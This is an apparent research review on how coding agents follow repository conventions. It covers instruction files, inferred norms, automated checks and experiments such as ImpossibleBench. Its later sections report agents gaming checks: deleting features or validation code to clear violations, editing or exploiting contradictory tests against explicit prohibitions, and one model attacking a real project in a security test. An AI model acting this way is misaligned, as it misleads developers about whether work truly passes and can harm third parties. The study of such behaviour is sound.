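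Mehtiyev and colleagues recommend correcting a stale line rather than deleting it. Without any test command, Sonnet had to work out how to run the tests and needed 7.8 tool calls, the same number as with the wrong command. Without the procedure, agents in 20 runs guessed the old folder from the structure of the code. Anthropic's documentation advises users to review their files periodically for outdated or conflicting instructions, but a person has to notice the error first. Mehtiyev and colleagues also propose several safeguards that they have not tested, including having the harness automatically check whether each path in the file exists.

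### When the file is right and the code is old

Xu and Wu recommend that every user add their sentence, and that companies build the same rule into their harnesses. This would help when the instruction file is out of date, but do harm when the code is, for example when a team has written down a new convention but not yet converted the old modules.

Xu and Wu present their experiment only as a test of stale files, but the agents had little evidence of which source was older. The file specified one convention and the code used the other, and Xu and Wu tested every kind of choice in both directions. The same projects could represent teams in the middle of a migration. Under that interpretation, the agents did what the team wanted in 90.1% of choices without the sentence, and in at most 8.6% with it.

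If agents behave the same way whichever source is right, this gives a rough break-even point. Let *p* be the share of disagreements in which the file is the outdated source:

```
correct choices with the sentence    = 0.914 p + 0.086 (1 − p)
correct choices without the sentence = 0.042 p + 0.901 (1 − p)
```

The two are equal when *p* is about 0.48. The sentence therefore helps only if the file is the outdated source in roughly half of disagreements or more, assuming both kinds of mistake are equally harmful.

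For rules about which parts of a project may import which others, the file is probably the outdated source much less often than that. Ghimire and Damian found 33 such rules that were already broken when they were written down, 26 of them only by imports older than the project's first instruction file. Only four rules held at first and were broken later. The study covered only a short period after each project adopted a file, so more rules may go stale in time, but so far most of these disagreements came from old code.

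Several of the broken rules described a migration. One project banned imports of Material UI, a library of interface components, explaining that "we are actively removing it". The code had 132 such imports when the rule appeared and 74 by the end of the study. An agent given Xu and Wu's sentence might conclude that the imports were the convention and add another. The explanation might stop it, but nobody has tested that. Similarly, agents in the `STYLE.md` experiment used whole cents for money even though old code used floating point, and a general preference for existing code could have led them to use floating point too.

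In all 160 runs, agents given the second half of the sentence reported the conflicts they found, which limits the damage. A developer who reads the reports can decide whether the instruction file or the code is wrong and correct it. But if the agent works alone for hours, it may use the old convention in many new files before the developer reads them.

Another difficulty is that the sentence is in a developer's personal file, so it applies to every project, including those in the middle of a migration. It has the same rank as the project's own file because both harnesses put the two in the same message. It also comes first, and according to OpenAI's documentation, later guidance in the prompt overrides earlier guidance. It probably prevailed anyway because it addressed the conflict directly. A project rule stating that it takes precedence over existing code would be just as direct but require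 the opposite, and no study has tested the two together.

Settling precedence line by line is safer. Xu and Wu themselves distinguish a rule for the agent, such as running the tests before a commit, from a description of the code, which the agent could check. If a description is wrong, the agent should go by the code, but a rule may be correct even if much of the code breaks it. The wording often doesn't show whether a line is a rule or a description, since "use `print()` for progress messages" could be either. Ghimire and Damian suggest stating the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. For the accounting package, that could be: "Reports use only the public methods of `Account`. `yearly.py` still reads `_entries` and is due for conversion, so don't copy it."

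## How can unwritten conventions be found, and rules made to hold?

People can only write down the rules they know, and many conventions exist only in the code, in old review comments or in maintainers' memories. Agents also don't always follow the rules that are written down. Researchers have built some tools that collect a project's conventions automatically, and others that turn written rules into checks that a program runs on the agent's work.

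### Inferring a convention from code

*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RepoNorm, a tool from October 2026 that analyses a repository before any coding task begins. It collects "norms", which include project constraints and established behaviour that new code should preserve. Each norm consists of a rule, the files it covers, the condition under which it applies and any exceptions.

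Some norms are already written down in a project's documentation, configuration files and automated workflows. RepoNorm scans these and uses a language model to extract candidate rules. It then checks that the passage quoted for each rule exists and that the rule goes no further than the passage supports. For example, "For new tests, use pytest" doesn't support a rule that all existing tests must use pytest.

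Unstated norms take more work. The paper's example comes from Jinja, a Python library that fills in templates for web pages and other text. A Jinja filter is a function that a template applies to a value. For example, the `first` filter returns the first item of a list.

1. A model reads the code in small pieces and notes what each piece does. The filters `first` and `random` are written differently, but given an empty list, both return Jinja's "undefined" value, a placeholder for a missing result.
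2. The model proposes a rule: any filter that reduces a sequence to a single value returns the undefined value on empty input.
3. RepoNorm lists every function in the filters file and inspects them, or a sample if there are too many. The filters `last`, `min` and `max` support the rule. But `sum` normally returns zero for an empty list and `join` returns an empty string, so both are counterexamples. Because `min` and `max` share a helper function, RepoNorm doesn't count them as independent support.
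4. RepoNorm narrows the rule to filters that select one of the items they receive. This excludes `sum` and `join`, and RepoNorm checks the narrower rule again.
5. A separate stage accepts the rule, rejects it or holds it for review. It can search the Git history for more evidence. In this case, the history shows that developers kept the behaviour when they reorganised the asynchronous versions of the filters.
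6. RepoNorm writes the accepted norms to Markdown files organised by the paths they govern. An agent about to edit `src/jinja2/filters.py` can look up that path and read the norm with its conditions and evidence.

Searching for counterexamples is the main improvement over an agent that copies whatever it happens to open. An agent that had read only `first` and `random` would have had no reason to treat `sum` differently.

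The method still depends on the code being mostly right. If every report in the accounting package read `_entries`, RepoNorm would find no counterexamples and might record the shortcut as the convention. If two reports used `entries_in()` and only `yearly.py` read `_entries`, RepoNorm would have to classify `yearly.py` as a legitimate exception or a leftover. The Git history could help by showing that `yearly.py` was older than `entries_in()`.

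### Two patches that passed their tests

He and colleagues show what can go wrong without such norms. In one task, Qwen 3.5 Flash added a case-insensitive option to Jinja's `groupby` filter. The change passed 171 checks of its function, and the agent also wrote tests and updated the function's description. But Jinja's contribution guide requires a changelog entry in `CHANGES.rst` for code changes, and the agent didn't write one.

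In another task, DeepSeek V4 Flash added a way to encode text in chunks to Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens. Tiktoken's encoder rejects text containing surrogates, code values that normally work in pairs to represent one character. The existing method catches the error, repairs the text and tries again, and a comment in the code explains why. The agent's new code called the encoder directly, without this safeguard, but still passed all 18 checks.

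The task description hadn't mentioned the changelog, and no test of `groupby` could have revealed the missing entry. The Tiktoken agent evidently knew about the safeguard, since the task told it to preserve the safeguard in the ordinary path and it did. But nobody had told it that the same safeguard applied to new paths. A better test could have caught the missing safeguard, because leaving it out changes what the program does.

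### What the collected norms changed

To test RepoNorm, He and colleagues built a benchmark of 121 tasks from six fairly small Python projects. They linked the tasks to 160 norms, with an automatic check for each. They ran three inexpensive models, all of which have newer successors, in one open-source harness. These are the average compliance rates per task:

| Model | All norms, without RepoNorm | All norms, with it | Relative gain | Norms absent from the prompt, without RepoNorm | Norms absent from the prompt, with it | Relative gain |
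|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.58% | 72.64% | 10.77% | 52.07% | 61.28% | 17.69% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 63.93% | 68.67% | 7.42% | 50.12% | 55.81% | 11.34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.61% | 63.38% | 10.03% | 43.36% | 49.68% | 14.59% |

The paper's abstract gives relative gains, which sound larger than the absolute gains of about 5 to 9 percentage points. Even with RepoNorm, agents broke 39% to 50% of the norms that the prompt didn't mention. The gains are probably real, because the confidence intervals exclude zero for all three models, but each model attempted each task only once per condition.

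Nearly all of the improvement was in following norms about work that accompanies a code change, such as tests, documentation, changelog entries and type annotations. Compliance with these norms rose from 25–34% to 33–49%. Compliance with norms about runtime behaviour, dependencies and public interfaces did not detectably change, but agents already followed 88–96% of them. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether collected norms would help with a rule like the one about `_entries`.

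More text alone didn't produce the gains. The researchers also gave agents documentation generated by CodeWiki, a tool that explains how a repository works, and overall compliance barely changed. Gloaguen and colleagues similarly found that generated overviews did little for task success.

Task success rose by 5.8 to 9.1 percentage points with RepoNorm, but none of these increases was statistically significant. Very few changes both worked and followed every applicable norm. With DeepSeek, the best of the three, the number of such changes rose from 4 to 10 out of 121 tasks. Agents also used about a third more tokens when they had the norms.

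The gains were modest partly because RepoNorm missed most of the norms in the benchmark. It fully covered 35 of the 160 (22%), or 63 if partial coverage counts. When an automated reviewer accepted more of the uncertain candidates, full coverage rose to 52.5%, but the share of correct entries fell from 86% to 75%.

### When an inferred rule is wrong

The 86% comes from a sample of 300 accepted norms. He and colleagues counted a norm as wrong if any part of it was inaccurate, so some of the other 14% may still be useful. But the 14 sets contained 1,990 norms, or about 142 each, and at that rate about 20 norms in each set would contain an error.

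A wrong norm can be worse than none, because agents tend to follow written statements even when the code contradicts them. If RepoNorm had delivered its first guess about Jinja before finding the counterexamples, an agent adding a filter that totals prices might have made the filter return the undefined value for an empty list. An empty shopping basket would then show a blank instead of zero.

The study doesn't report how agents fared with the wrong entries. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) offers some evidence from outside repository coding. Its agents wrote rules for themselves from experience. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, the harmful rules told agents to submit an answer when finishing a task, even if the task expected none. Agents with these rules failed more of the tasks that expected no answer. The model that wrote the rules was told only whether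 each attempt passed, and it invented requirements for a checker it never saw. When it could see the failed tests, it wrote no such rules.

Anyone who uses a model to collect rules therefore needs to make it show its evidence. Even for rules already written down, Dang and colleagues told the model extracting them to read each page in full, use no prior knowledge of the repository and never reconstruct text from memory. Human review also remains common. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) reports that people took part in the final decision on 78% of AI-written changes to instruction files. The problems it lists include invented rules that don't match the repository and rules that apply too broadly.

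### Collecting rules from review comments

Code review is a better place to look for a convention that the existing code breaks. If the maintainers of the accounting package have objected in review to code that reads `_entries`, their comments record the rule even if every report still reads the list.

*From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) studies Kleene, a system that collects human reviewers' comments at GA technologies, a Japanese property-technology company. Kleene also reviews developers' changes before human reviewers see them. To avoid storing advice that a model would give anyway, it has a model review the same change up to three times without seeing the human comment. It drafts a rule only if the model never makes the same point. In 627 of 974 recorded tests (64%), the model never did.

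The extracted rules often went beyond what the reviewers had said. The researchers looked for the source of 56 clauses, from 12 rules, that Kleene had given as reasons for later comments. Only 2 were explicit in the original discussion. Another 38 added something to a point a reviewer had made, and the researchers could find no source for the remaining 16.

Some of these additions were useful. One reviewer had only suggested a minimum and maximum number of IDs in a list. In writing the rule, the model added an explanation about work that grows with each item, and two months later Kleene cited that explanation when a developer put an error notification inside a loop. The developer's change was then recorded as fixed. But a team that adopts such rules should know that they contain the model's reasoning as well as the reviewers' advice.

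Recording exceptions may also matter. In an experiment with 20 constructed changes, a reviewing model caught 3 of 10 problems without help, 8 with the original discussion and 10 with the extracted rule. In five cases where the rule's exception applied, it called for an unwanted change four times with the discussion and twice with the rule, which stated the exception. The experiment is too small to show that extracting the rule works better than giving the model the discussion.

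### Turning a sentence into a check

Once a rule is written down, a program can sometimes check whether the agent followed it. *TellOnce* compared several ways to supply past corrections to six models, using 29 checks on tasks from real coding sessions. Agents met 31.6% of the preferences with no rules, 55.0% with all the rules as text, and 54.0% with only the relevant rules. When the relevant rules also came with explicit conditions and a check during the work, the figure rose to 70.1%. The rules' format also changed, so the checks may not account for all of that gain.

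Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a system that creates checks automatically from an instruction file. It keeps each line together with its headings, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" doesn't become a rule for the whole project. A model rewrites the line as a complete statement, and the system generates one of four kinds of check:

- For commands, a small program stands in front of tools such as `npm` and blocks forbidden uses before they run.
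- For code patterns, a program searches the parsed source text.
- For the structure of the project, a program examines file locations and the graph of which files import which.
- For rules that depend on intent, a model reads the change and issues a warning, which doesn't block anything.

Two examples from Microsoft's VS Code editor show the difference between the last two kinds. The instruction file describes layers that run from `base`, which holds basic utilities, up to `workbench`, the main application. An agent might put a general file-path utility in `workbench` because the code that calls it is there. Sharma's system generates a check that rejects files outside four named folders of `workbench`.

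But the lines in VS Code's file only describe what those four folders contain and don't forbid others, so the check, though precise and easy to run, enforces a rule the maintainers didn't write. In Sharma's own example, the calling code is in a fifth folder, `workbench/common`, which the generated rule would reject. The check would also accept the misplaced utility in any of the four permitted folders.

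The other VS Code rule closely resembles the one about `_entries`. A component must not use another component's storage keys, the names under which that component saves its data, and should go through a proper interface instead. Violations don't show up in the import graph because a key is just text, so the system uses a model to find them. For example, the model might flag the settings component for reading `terminal.integrated.fontSize`, a key that belongs to the terminal. A simple program could also catch many of these cases if every key began with its owner's name, which would serve the same purpose as the underscore in `_entries`.

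For the evaluation, Sharma ran GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. For each of the 12 projects, a model generated an `AGENTS.md` from the project's documentation and settings. In two of the conditions, the agent received up to five rounds of feedback, either from a second model or from the generated checks.

| What the agent had | Changes that passed every check | Tasks solved | Both |
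|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file only | 67.0% | 53.0% | 36.7% |
| File and feedback from a second model | 50.3% | 52.3% | 28.3% |
| File and feedback from the checks | 88.3% | 57.3% | 52.0% |

The 88.3% is a generous figure because the changes were scored by the same checks whose output the agent had used to make its fixes. It shows that agents can satisfy a check when they see its output, but not how many violations the checks missed. The checks also reported some false violations. Human annotators examined 384 of the violations reported in existing code and judged 82.8% to be genuine.

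The figures for the second model are doubtful. The paper reports 151 clean changes and an average of 1.01 violations for that group both when the checks judged it and when the second model did. One set of figures may have been copied over the other, so the table doesn't reliably show that a model's feedback reduces compliance.

Agents completed tasks more often with the checks, but this difference would no longer be significant after a standard correction for Sharma's three comparisons. Still, there is no sign that enforcing the rules made agents solve fewer tasks overall.

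### Clearing a violation without repairing it

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in 25 proposed changes to ten open-source projects. Many of the defects broke project rules, for example by making a data module import a web route. Claude Code then tried to repair each change five times on its own and five times with findings from a commercial checker, which gave the location of a violation and the goal of the repair. Wynter works for the company that makes the checker, but a separate program scored the results.

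The table shows the share of 125 runs in which the agent repaired everything, with code that compiled and kept the new feature. It also shows how often the agent removed the feature instead:

| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with findings | Feature removed, alone | Feature removed, findings without a deletion check | Feature removed, findings with a deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 13 | 19 | 7 |
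| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 44 | 17 | 0 |

Anthropic has since released newer versions of Haiku and Fable. The gains are large, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking. The checker had each project's rules, while an agent working alone usually had to find them. The two groups also had different instructions, and only agents with findings could get a second session. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from filling in missing specifications.

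Deleting a new file removes any violation in it, so a checker that looks only for violations will count the deletion as a success. Adding a check for deleted files mostly solved that problem, but agents found other ways to satisfy a rule. In two Python changes, they sometimes removed a forbidden import by deleting the validation code that needed it. A project needs tests of the requested behaviour as well as checks for constraints, because a wrong repair can pass either one alone.

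Agents may also treat a checker's report as complete. One change broke four calls to a function, but the checker reported only one. Haiku usually fixed only that call, although it fixed all four in every run without the checker.

### Protecting `_entries` in practice

Maintainers of the accounting package could enforce their rule in several ways:

| Means | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
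| Visibility rules in the language | In Java, the compiler rejects code outside the class that reads a `private` field | Python has no equivalent; two leading underscores only disguise the name |
| A lint rule against private members | Any direct use of `account._entries` in a report | Indirect access, such as `getattr(account, "_entries")` |
| An import-boundary test | A report that imports an internal module, such as `accounts/_storage.py` | `account._entries`, which needs no import |
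| Review by a second model | Indirect access, or a new method that exposes too much | Some violations, and it may raise false alarms |

A linter is a program that searches source text for unwanted patterns. Common Python linters have a rule against using underscored names from outside their class, but a project may need to turn it on or make exceptions. The maintainers could also write a narrow version as an ordinary test:

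```python
# tests/test_boundaries.py
import ast
from pathlib import Path

DUE_FOR_CONVERSION = {"yearly.py"}

def test_reports_do_not_read_entries():
    for path in Path("reports").rglob("*.py"):
        if path.name in DUE_FOR_CONVERSION:
            continue
        for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(path.read_text())):
            if isinstance(node, ast.Attribute):
                assert node.attr != "_entries", (
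                    f"{path}:{node.lineno} reads _entries; "
                    "add a public method to Account instead")
```

This test parses each report and fails if it finds `_entries` after a dot. The monthly statement would fail this test even though it passes its own. The error message gives the agent the location and instructions for what to do instead, much like the findings in Wynter's study. The test also lists `yearly.py` as an exception, so the old code doesn't block new work.

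Somebody has to write such a rule, because general-purpose tools don't come with it. Wynter ran nine free analysis tools with their standard settings, and together they found 8 of the 31 planted defects. The Rust compiler and its linter found 6 of the 8, partly because some projects had already put their rules into their build settings.

Even a good check can be satisfied in a poor way. An agent could add this method to `Account`:

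```python
def entries(self):
    return self._entries
```

The report can now call `account.entries()`, and the test, the linter and the import check all pass. But the method returns the account's own list, so any caller could empty the account by clearing that list. Returning a new list of one month's entries would be safer. Deciding how much a public interface should expose takes judgement, so a second reviewer is useful here.

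That reviewer can be another model if it is given the rule. Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, tested four small open models on written design decisions from 109 projects. In a sample of 305 decisions that people had checked, the most accurate model found 88% of the violations, and 93% of the violations it reported were real. Newer models would probably do better. The four models made most of their mistakes on decisions about deployment, broad principles and the interaction between modules. The `_entries` rule is fairly explicit, but judging whether a new method respects its purpose is closer to these harder cases.

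Asking for a general review is less promising. In Wynter's study, comments from GitHub Copilot's default code review did not significantly increase the share of defects that agents repaired. Wynter did not test the reviewer with the projects' rules added.

### Rules for programs and rules for judgement

A program can check whether a rule was kept if the answer is visible in something it can inspect, such as the source text, a file's location or the command that the agent ran. It can check "Reports do not use `_entries`", for example. Checking "Public methods of `Account` should not reveal how it stores its data" requires someone to interpret the code, and "keep `Account` simple" may be too vague to check even that way.

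Estimates of how many rules a program can check depend on where the rules come from. Of the 788 checks that Sharma's system generated, 88% were programs and the rest were questions for a model. But the instruction files came partly from linter settings and automated workflows, which tend to contain rules that a program can check. With real files, Voria and colleagues obtained usable scripts for only about a quarter of the candidate instructions. Programs often cannot check even rules about imports. Ghimire and Damian found 357 sentences stating such a rule and could check 176 of them against the code.

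*TellOnce* sorts rules in a sensible way. A program checks simple rules, and a model uses the evidence to check rules that need interpretation. A clear rule without a reliable check remains as guidance, while an ambiguous one stays inactive until somebody clarifies it. Before using a check, the system creates examples that follow the rule, break it or fall outside it, and the check must classify all of them correctly.

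ContextCov treats ambiguity more strictly. It interprets "Use pnpm" as a ban on three competing package managers throughout the project, even if the developer meant only one folder. Sharma argues that false alarms encourage developers to make their instructions more precise. That may work while a developer is watching, but an agent working alone for hours could spend that time obeying a mistaken rule. A new check is therefore safer as a warning until the maintainers have seen what it flags.

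Some checks may also no longer be needed. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, reran five tasks in which agents had made mistakes in a personal repository of notes and scripts, with and without the fixes added at the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the tasks, and in three of them the mistake didn't return even without the fix. In the fourth, agents again left outdated counts in the documentation unless an automatic check stopped them. The experiment used three runs per condition in one repository, so it is only weak evidence that newer models make some old rules unnecessary.

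If the maintainers rename the `_entries` list to `_ledger` and forget to update its test, the test will pass every time, even when a new report reads `account._ledger`. A general lint rule against underscored names would still catch that report.

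## Is a broken constraint the fault of the specification or of the model?

A boundary test can show that a new report reads `account._entries`, but not why the agent wrote it that way. The session log can show whether the rule against this was in the agent's context. If it wasn't, the agent can't have disobeyed the rule, but it might have written the same code with the rule in context. A single log records only one of these situations, so maintainers who want to know whether better instructions would have helped have to run the task both with and without the rule.

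### Running the task with and without the rule

The comparison needs many runs of the same task with the same model and harness, each on a fresh copy of the repository. In half of them, the maintainers remove the rule from every place where the agent might find it. In the other half, they put it where the harness loads it, and they check the log to make sure that the text was still in the context when the agent wrote the code. Then they count violations:

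```
share explained by     violations without the rule − violations with it
missing context     =  ------------------------------------------------
                                 violations without the rule
```

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent reads `_entries` in 80 of 100 runs without any rule, but in only 30 of 100 when `AGENTS.md` includes the line "Respect the module boundaries of `accounts/`". Missing context would then explain 50 of the original 80 violations, or 62.5%. The other 30 would need another explanation.

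The 62.5% is also the chance that the rule would have prevented any one violation in the runs without it, but only if the rule never causes a violation itself. It could cause one if an agent took "respect the module boundaries" as a ban on editing `account.py` and read `_entries` in a run where it would otherwise have added a public method. If the rule prevented 55 violations and caused 5, the count would still fall from 80 to 30, but the rule would have prevented 69% of the original violations.

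The sample also has to be fairly large. The margin of error on a fall of 50 points is about 12 points either way with 100 runs on each side, and about 31 with 15.

The share of a project's violations caused by missing context depends on how often the rule reaches the model. If the rule reaches it in 40 of every 100 sessions, maintainers can expect 48 violations in the 60 sessions without the rule and 12 in the 40 with it. Loading the rule every time would cut total violations from 60 to 30, so missing context accounts for half of them. In a project that already loads the rule every time, missing context accounts for none of the violations, even with the same agent and the same rule.

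Experiments give very different answers. In the Flask services, a written rule raised joint success from 0 of 120 runs to 117 of 120, so missing context explained nearly all the failures. In SWE-Gate, the share of working solutions that broke the constraint fell only from 49% to 34% when the models received it, so missing context explained about 30% of the violations. That figure is approximate because the models didn't solve exactly the same tasks in both conditions. The Flask rule explicitly overrode the existing code, while SWE-Gate's tasks made the natural repair break the constraint. The share of failures caused by missing context therefore depends on the rule, the task and the model.

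The calculation needs runs without the rule, so it is impossible where there are none, as with the instructions that agents never followed in real commits. If a rule matches the agent's default behaviour, there are no failures to divide between the specification and the model.

### What can hide in the remainder

It would be easy to put the 30 remaining violations down to disobedience. But the rule was vague, `yearly.py` still contradicted it, and the agent may not have known how to comply. The maintainers can test each of these by changing one more thing. The numbers are again invented:

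| Condition | Violations in 100 runs | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 80 | |
| Vague rule: "Respect the module boundaries" | 30 | 50 |
| Clear rule: "Use only public methods of `Account`; add one if none fits" | 16 | 14 |
| Clear rule, and `yearly.py` converted | 9 | 7 |

To test the agent's skill, they can explicitly ask it to add `entries_in()` and build the statement on it. If it fails in 4 of 100 attempts, lack of skill could explain up to 4 of the last 9 violations, leaving at least 5 still unexplained. A maintainer who had stopped after the first comparison would have blamed the model for 30 violations.

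How many violations are attributed to each cause depends on the order of the changes. Converting `yearly.py` first would probably have prevented some violations even without a rule, and the maintainers would then have attributed those to the bad precedent instead of the missing rule. The agent may also have lost track of the rule during a long session, so the last 5 violations were not necessarily disobedience.

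The comparison can also understate the model's share of the blame. Suppose an agent follows a rule only when it is written in capitals, with a reason and a list of forbidden workarounds. Better wording removes the violations, so the comparison attributes them to the specification, but a developer might fairly expect an agent to follow one plain sentence. The runs show which change would have prevented a violation. Whether the developer should have had to make that change depends on what an agent ought to work out for itself.

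One possible test is to give the same task, without the rule, to experienced engineers who have never seen the package. If 70 of 100 engineers read `_entries`, an agent that reads it in 80 of 100 runs is doing about as well as a newcomer would. If only 10 engineers do, the agent is missing something that most engineers infer from the underscore.

### What the developers expect an agent to infer

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents on how their models should handle unstated requirements. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally and attend to standards that the user hasn't stated. An unofficial *Glossary* of the constitution's terms includes preferences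 that the user might not think to mention among these standards. A rule that every maintainer of the accounting package takes for granted would fit that description, if Claude had some way to infer it.

Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's Model Spec approaches the same problem mainly through principles for action, whereas the constitution puts more weight on character. When OpenAI announced the October 2026 edition, it wrote that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent. Newsroom America reported two additions that bear on coding: a default of following relevant social and professional norms, which could cover leaving another module's internals alone, and a subsection on using earlier conversations and other context as evidence of what people want.

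The new edition asks a model to follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, but warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". According to Mowshowitz, when a request is ambiguous, a model should cover the possible meanings if it can, and check when it expects the person might not endorse the request on reflection.

The two documents differ less on when to infer than on how they describe the limits:

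- **Asking.** The constitution treats waiting for a human as a real cost. It suggests that Claude look for ways to pose a question while it keeps working, or make its choices clear and reversible, and it reserves the strongest case for pausing for the moment before a destructive action. In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) instead tied questions to assumptions: the model should consider which actions depend on a guess about the user's goals, and ask where appropriate. Its example of a misunderstood task was a request to clean up a desktop, which a model could take as permission to delete the files.
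- **Holding back.** When Claude meets an obstacle such as a failed test, the constitution prefers a report that it can't do the task as specified to a way around the safeguard. The Model Spec concentrates on side effects. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* expects a model in agentic work to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world. The October 2026 edition adds that the model should treat those effects as real unless someone explicitly says otherwise, and that it shouldn't get round a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly.

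Once the agent knows the rule, the ban on indirect action would rule out `getattr(account, "_entries")`, and probably also a new method that just returns the internal list.

Without the rule, neither document settles what to do about the monthly statement. Professional norms favour a new public method on `Account`. But the developer asked for a report, and an agent trying to limit side effects might avoid editing `account.py` and read the list instead. Adding one small method and mentioning it in the final reply seems to fit both texts best, because it doesn't affect existing callers and the developer can easily undo it. An agent that also rewrote `yearly.py` would be deciding for the maintainers what they wanted.

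These documents describe how the models should behave, but their actual behaviour can fall short. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A violation may therefore be a defect by the developer's own standard, even if the user's instructions were poor.

### When the tests contradict the specification

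A violation is harder to explain as an innocent guess when the instructions specify which of two conflicting demands matters more. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created such a conflict by changing the tests of existing programming tasks. In the version with contradictory tests, one line might require a function to return 4 for a given input, while the next requires 5 for the same input. No honest solution can pass both, so an agent that passes must have exploited the tests, and its pass rate on these tasks is also its violation rate.

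The researchers made 103 such tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, and 349 from SWE-bench Verified. The agents could see the tests and edit them, although every prompt prohibited changing them. To find out how much the wording mattered, the researchers wrote four prompts for the LiveCodeBench tasks:

1. The loosest asked the agent to implement the function according to the specification and "pass all tests".
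2. The second left out the demand to pass all tests.
3. The third asked the agent to look for flawed tests and explain what was wrong with them, and added that a correct implementation mattered more than passing them.
4. The strictest told the agent to stop if it found a flawed test, explain the problem, and not tailor the code to pass.

On the SWE-bench tasks, they compared a version of the strictest prompt with one similar to the second. They also tried giving agents a way out, a phrase that they could submit to call for a human and end the run. These are the violation rates that the paper gives for the contradictory tests:

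| Tasks and model | Looser prompt | Strictest prompt | With a way to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 | 92% | 1% | Not reported |
| LiveCodeBench, o3 | Over 85% | 33% | Not reported |
| SWE-bench, GPT-5 | 66% | 54% | 9% |
| SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% | Much smaller effect |
| SWE-bench, o3 | Not reported | 49% | 12% |

All three models are several generations old, so their violation rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the differences between conditions are more useful. On the short problems, clearer wording removed 99% of GPT-5's violations and at least three fifths of o3's. On the repository tasks, it removed only 18% of GPT-5's and 9% of Opus 4.1's. GPT-5's violations therefore seem to come mostly from unclear instructions on the short problems, and mostly from the model itself on the repository tasks.

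These percentages measure the effect of wording, not of missing context, because even the loosest prompt asked for code that followed the specification. That prompt was contradictory because the agent couldn't both follow the specification and pass all the tests. The second prompt removed the contradiction, but GPT-5 and o3 still exploited the tests more than 85% of the time.

Part of the remainder on the repository tasks seems to come from another conflict, between the prompt and the harness. The prompt told agents to stop when a test was wrong, but the harness kept them going for a fixed number of turns and returned feedback on every failed submission. Once the harness accepted requests for human help, GPT-5's rate of exploiting the tests fell from 54% to 9%. The restriction had been just as clear before this change, but the agent had no accepted way to obey it.

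Lack of skill is a poor explanation for these violations. More capable models generally exploited the tests more often, although the newer Claude models did so less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Agents were also more likely to cheat on the impossible version of a task when the original was easy. Some of their methods took considerable ingenuity. When a test expected one value to equal two different strings, GPT-5 passed it by writing a class whose objects counted as equal to any string.

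Restricting access to the tests also reduced violations. Hiding the tests cut the violation rate to near zero but made agents worse at the ordinary tasks. Making them read-only did not hurt ordinary performance and was particularly effective for Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing the tests, but agents could still write code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer. Zhong and colleagues recommend using one of these restrictions where practical, along with giving the agent a way to stop and ask for help.

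### Reasonable guesses and known rules

One argument for blaming the specification is that the maintainers of the accounting package had information the agent lacked. They knew why reports should avoid `_entries` and could have written it down in a sentence. The agent saw a request for a report, a class with no suitable public method, and an older report that read `_entries`, so copying that report was a reasonable guess. Human contributors overlook things too, as Farrag found in review comments.

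An agent that tried to infer every unwritten rule would sometimes infer the wrong one, and it might rewrite code that nobody had asked it to touch. Developers complain about that too, and OpenAI's warning against privately deciding what someone wants reflects the same concern. On this view, GPT-5's fall from 92% to 1% is to be expected from an agent that is willing to comply and needs to know which demand comes first.

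The opposing view is that a competent colleague is valuable in large part because they don't need such instructions. An engineer who joins a team doesn't need a rule against changing a test to make broken code pass. The underscore in `_entries` signals a similar constraint, though less strongly, and a good engineer who ignored it would at least say so. If an agent needs a written rule for everything that professionals take for granted, the instruction file will grow until the agent follows a smaller share of it.

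The case for blaming the model is strongest where the agent had the rule and understood it. Every prompt in *ImpossibleBench* prohibited modifying the tests, in capital letters, but modifying them accounted for more than 79% of the violations by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks. In one case, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed a test's assertion and added a comment explaining why the original was wrong. It may have been right about the test, but the prompt had told it to stop and report the problem. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed a UK AI Security Institute cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to attack a real software project. They found that the model often attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that this would harm real people.

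GPT-5 mostly stopped cheating once it had a way to end the task, as a defender of the first view can point out. That is a good reason to change the harness, but it doesn't show that the model is free of fault. An agent that follows a rule only when doing so also ends the task still tends to put finishing first. Zhong and colleagues suspect that training contributes, because models probably did most of their later training with tools, and more elaborate harnesses tended to produce more cheating. A tendency learned that way is a property of the model, even if a developer can suppress it with a better prompt.

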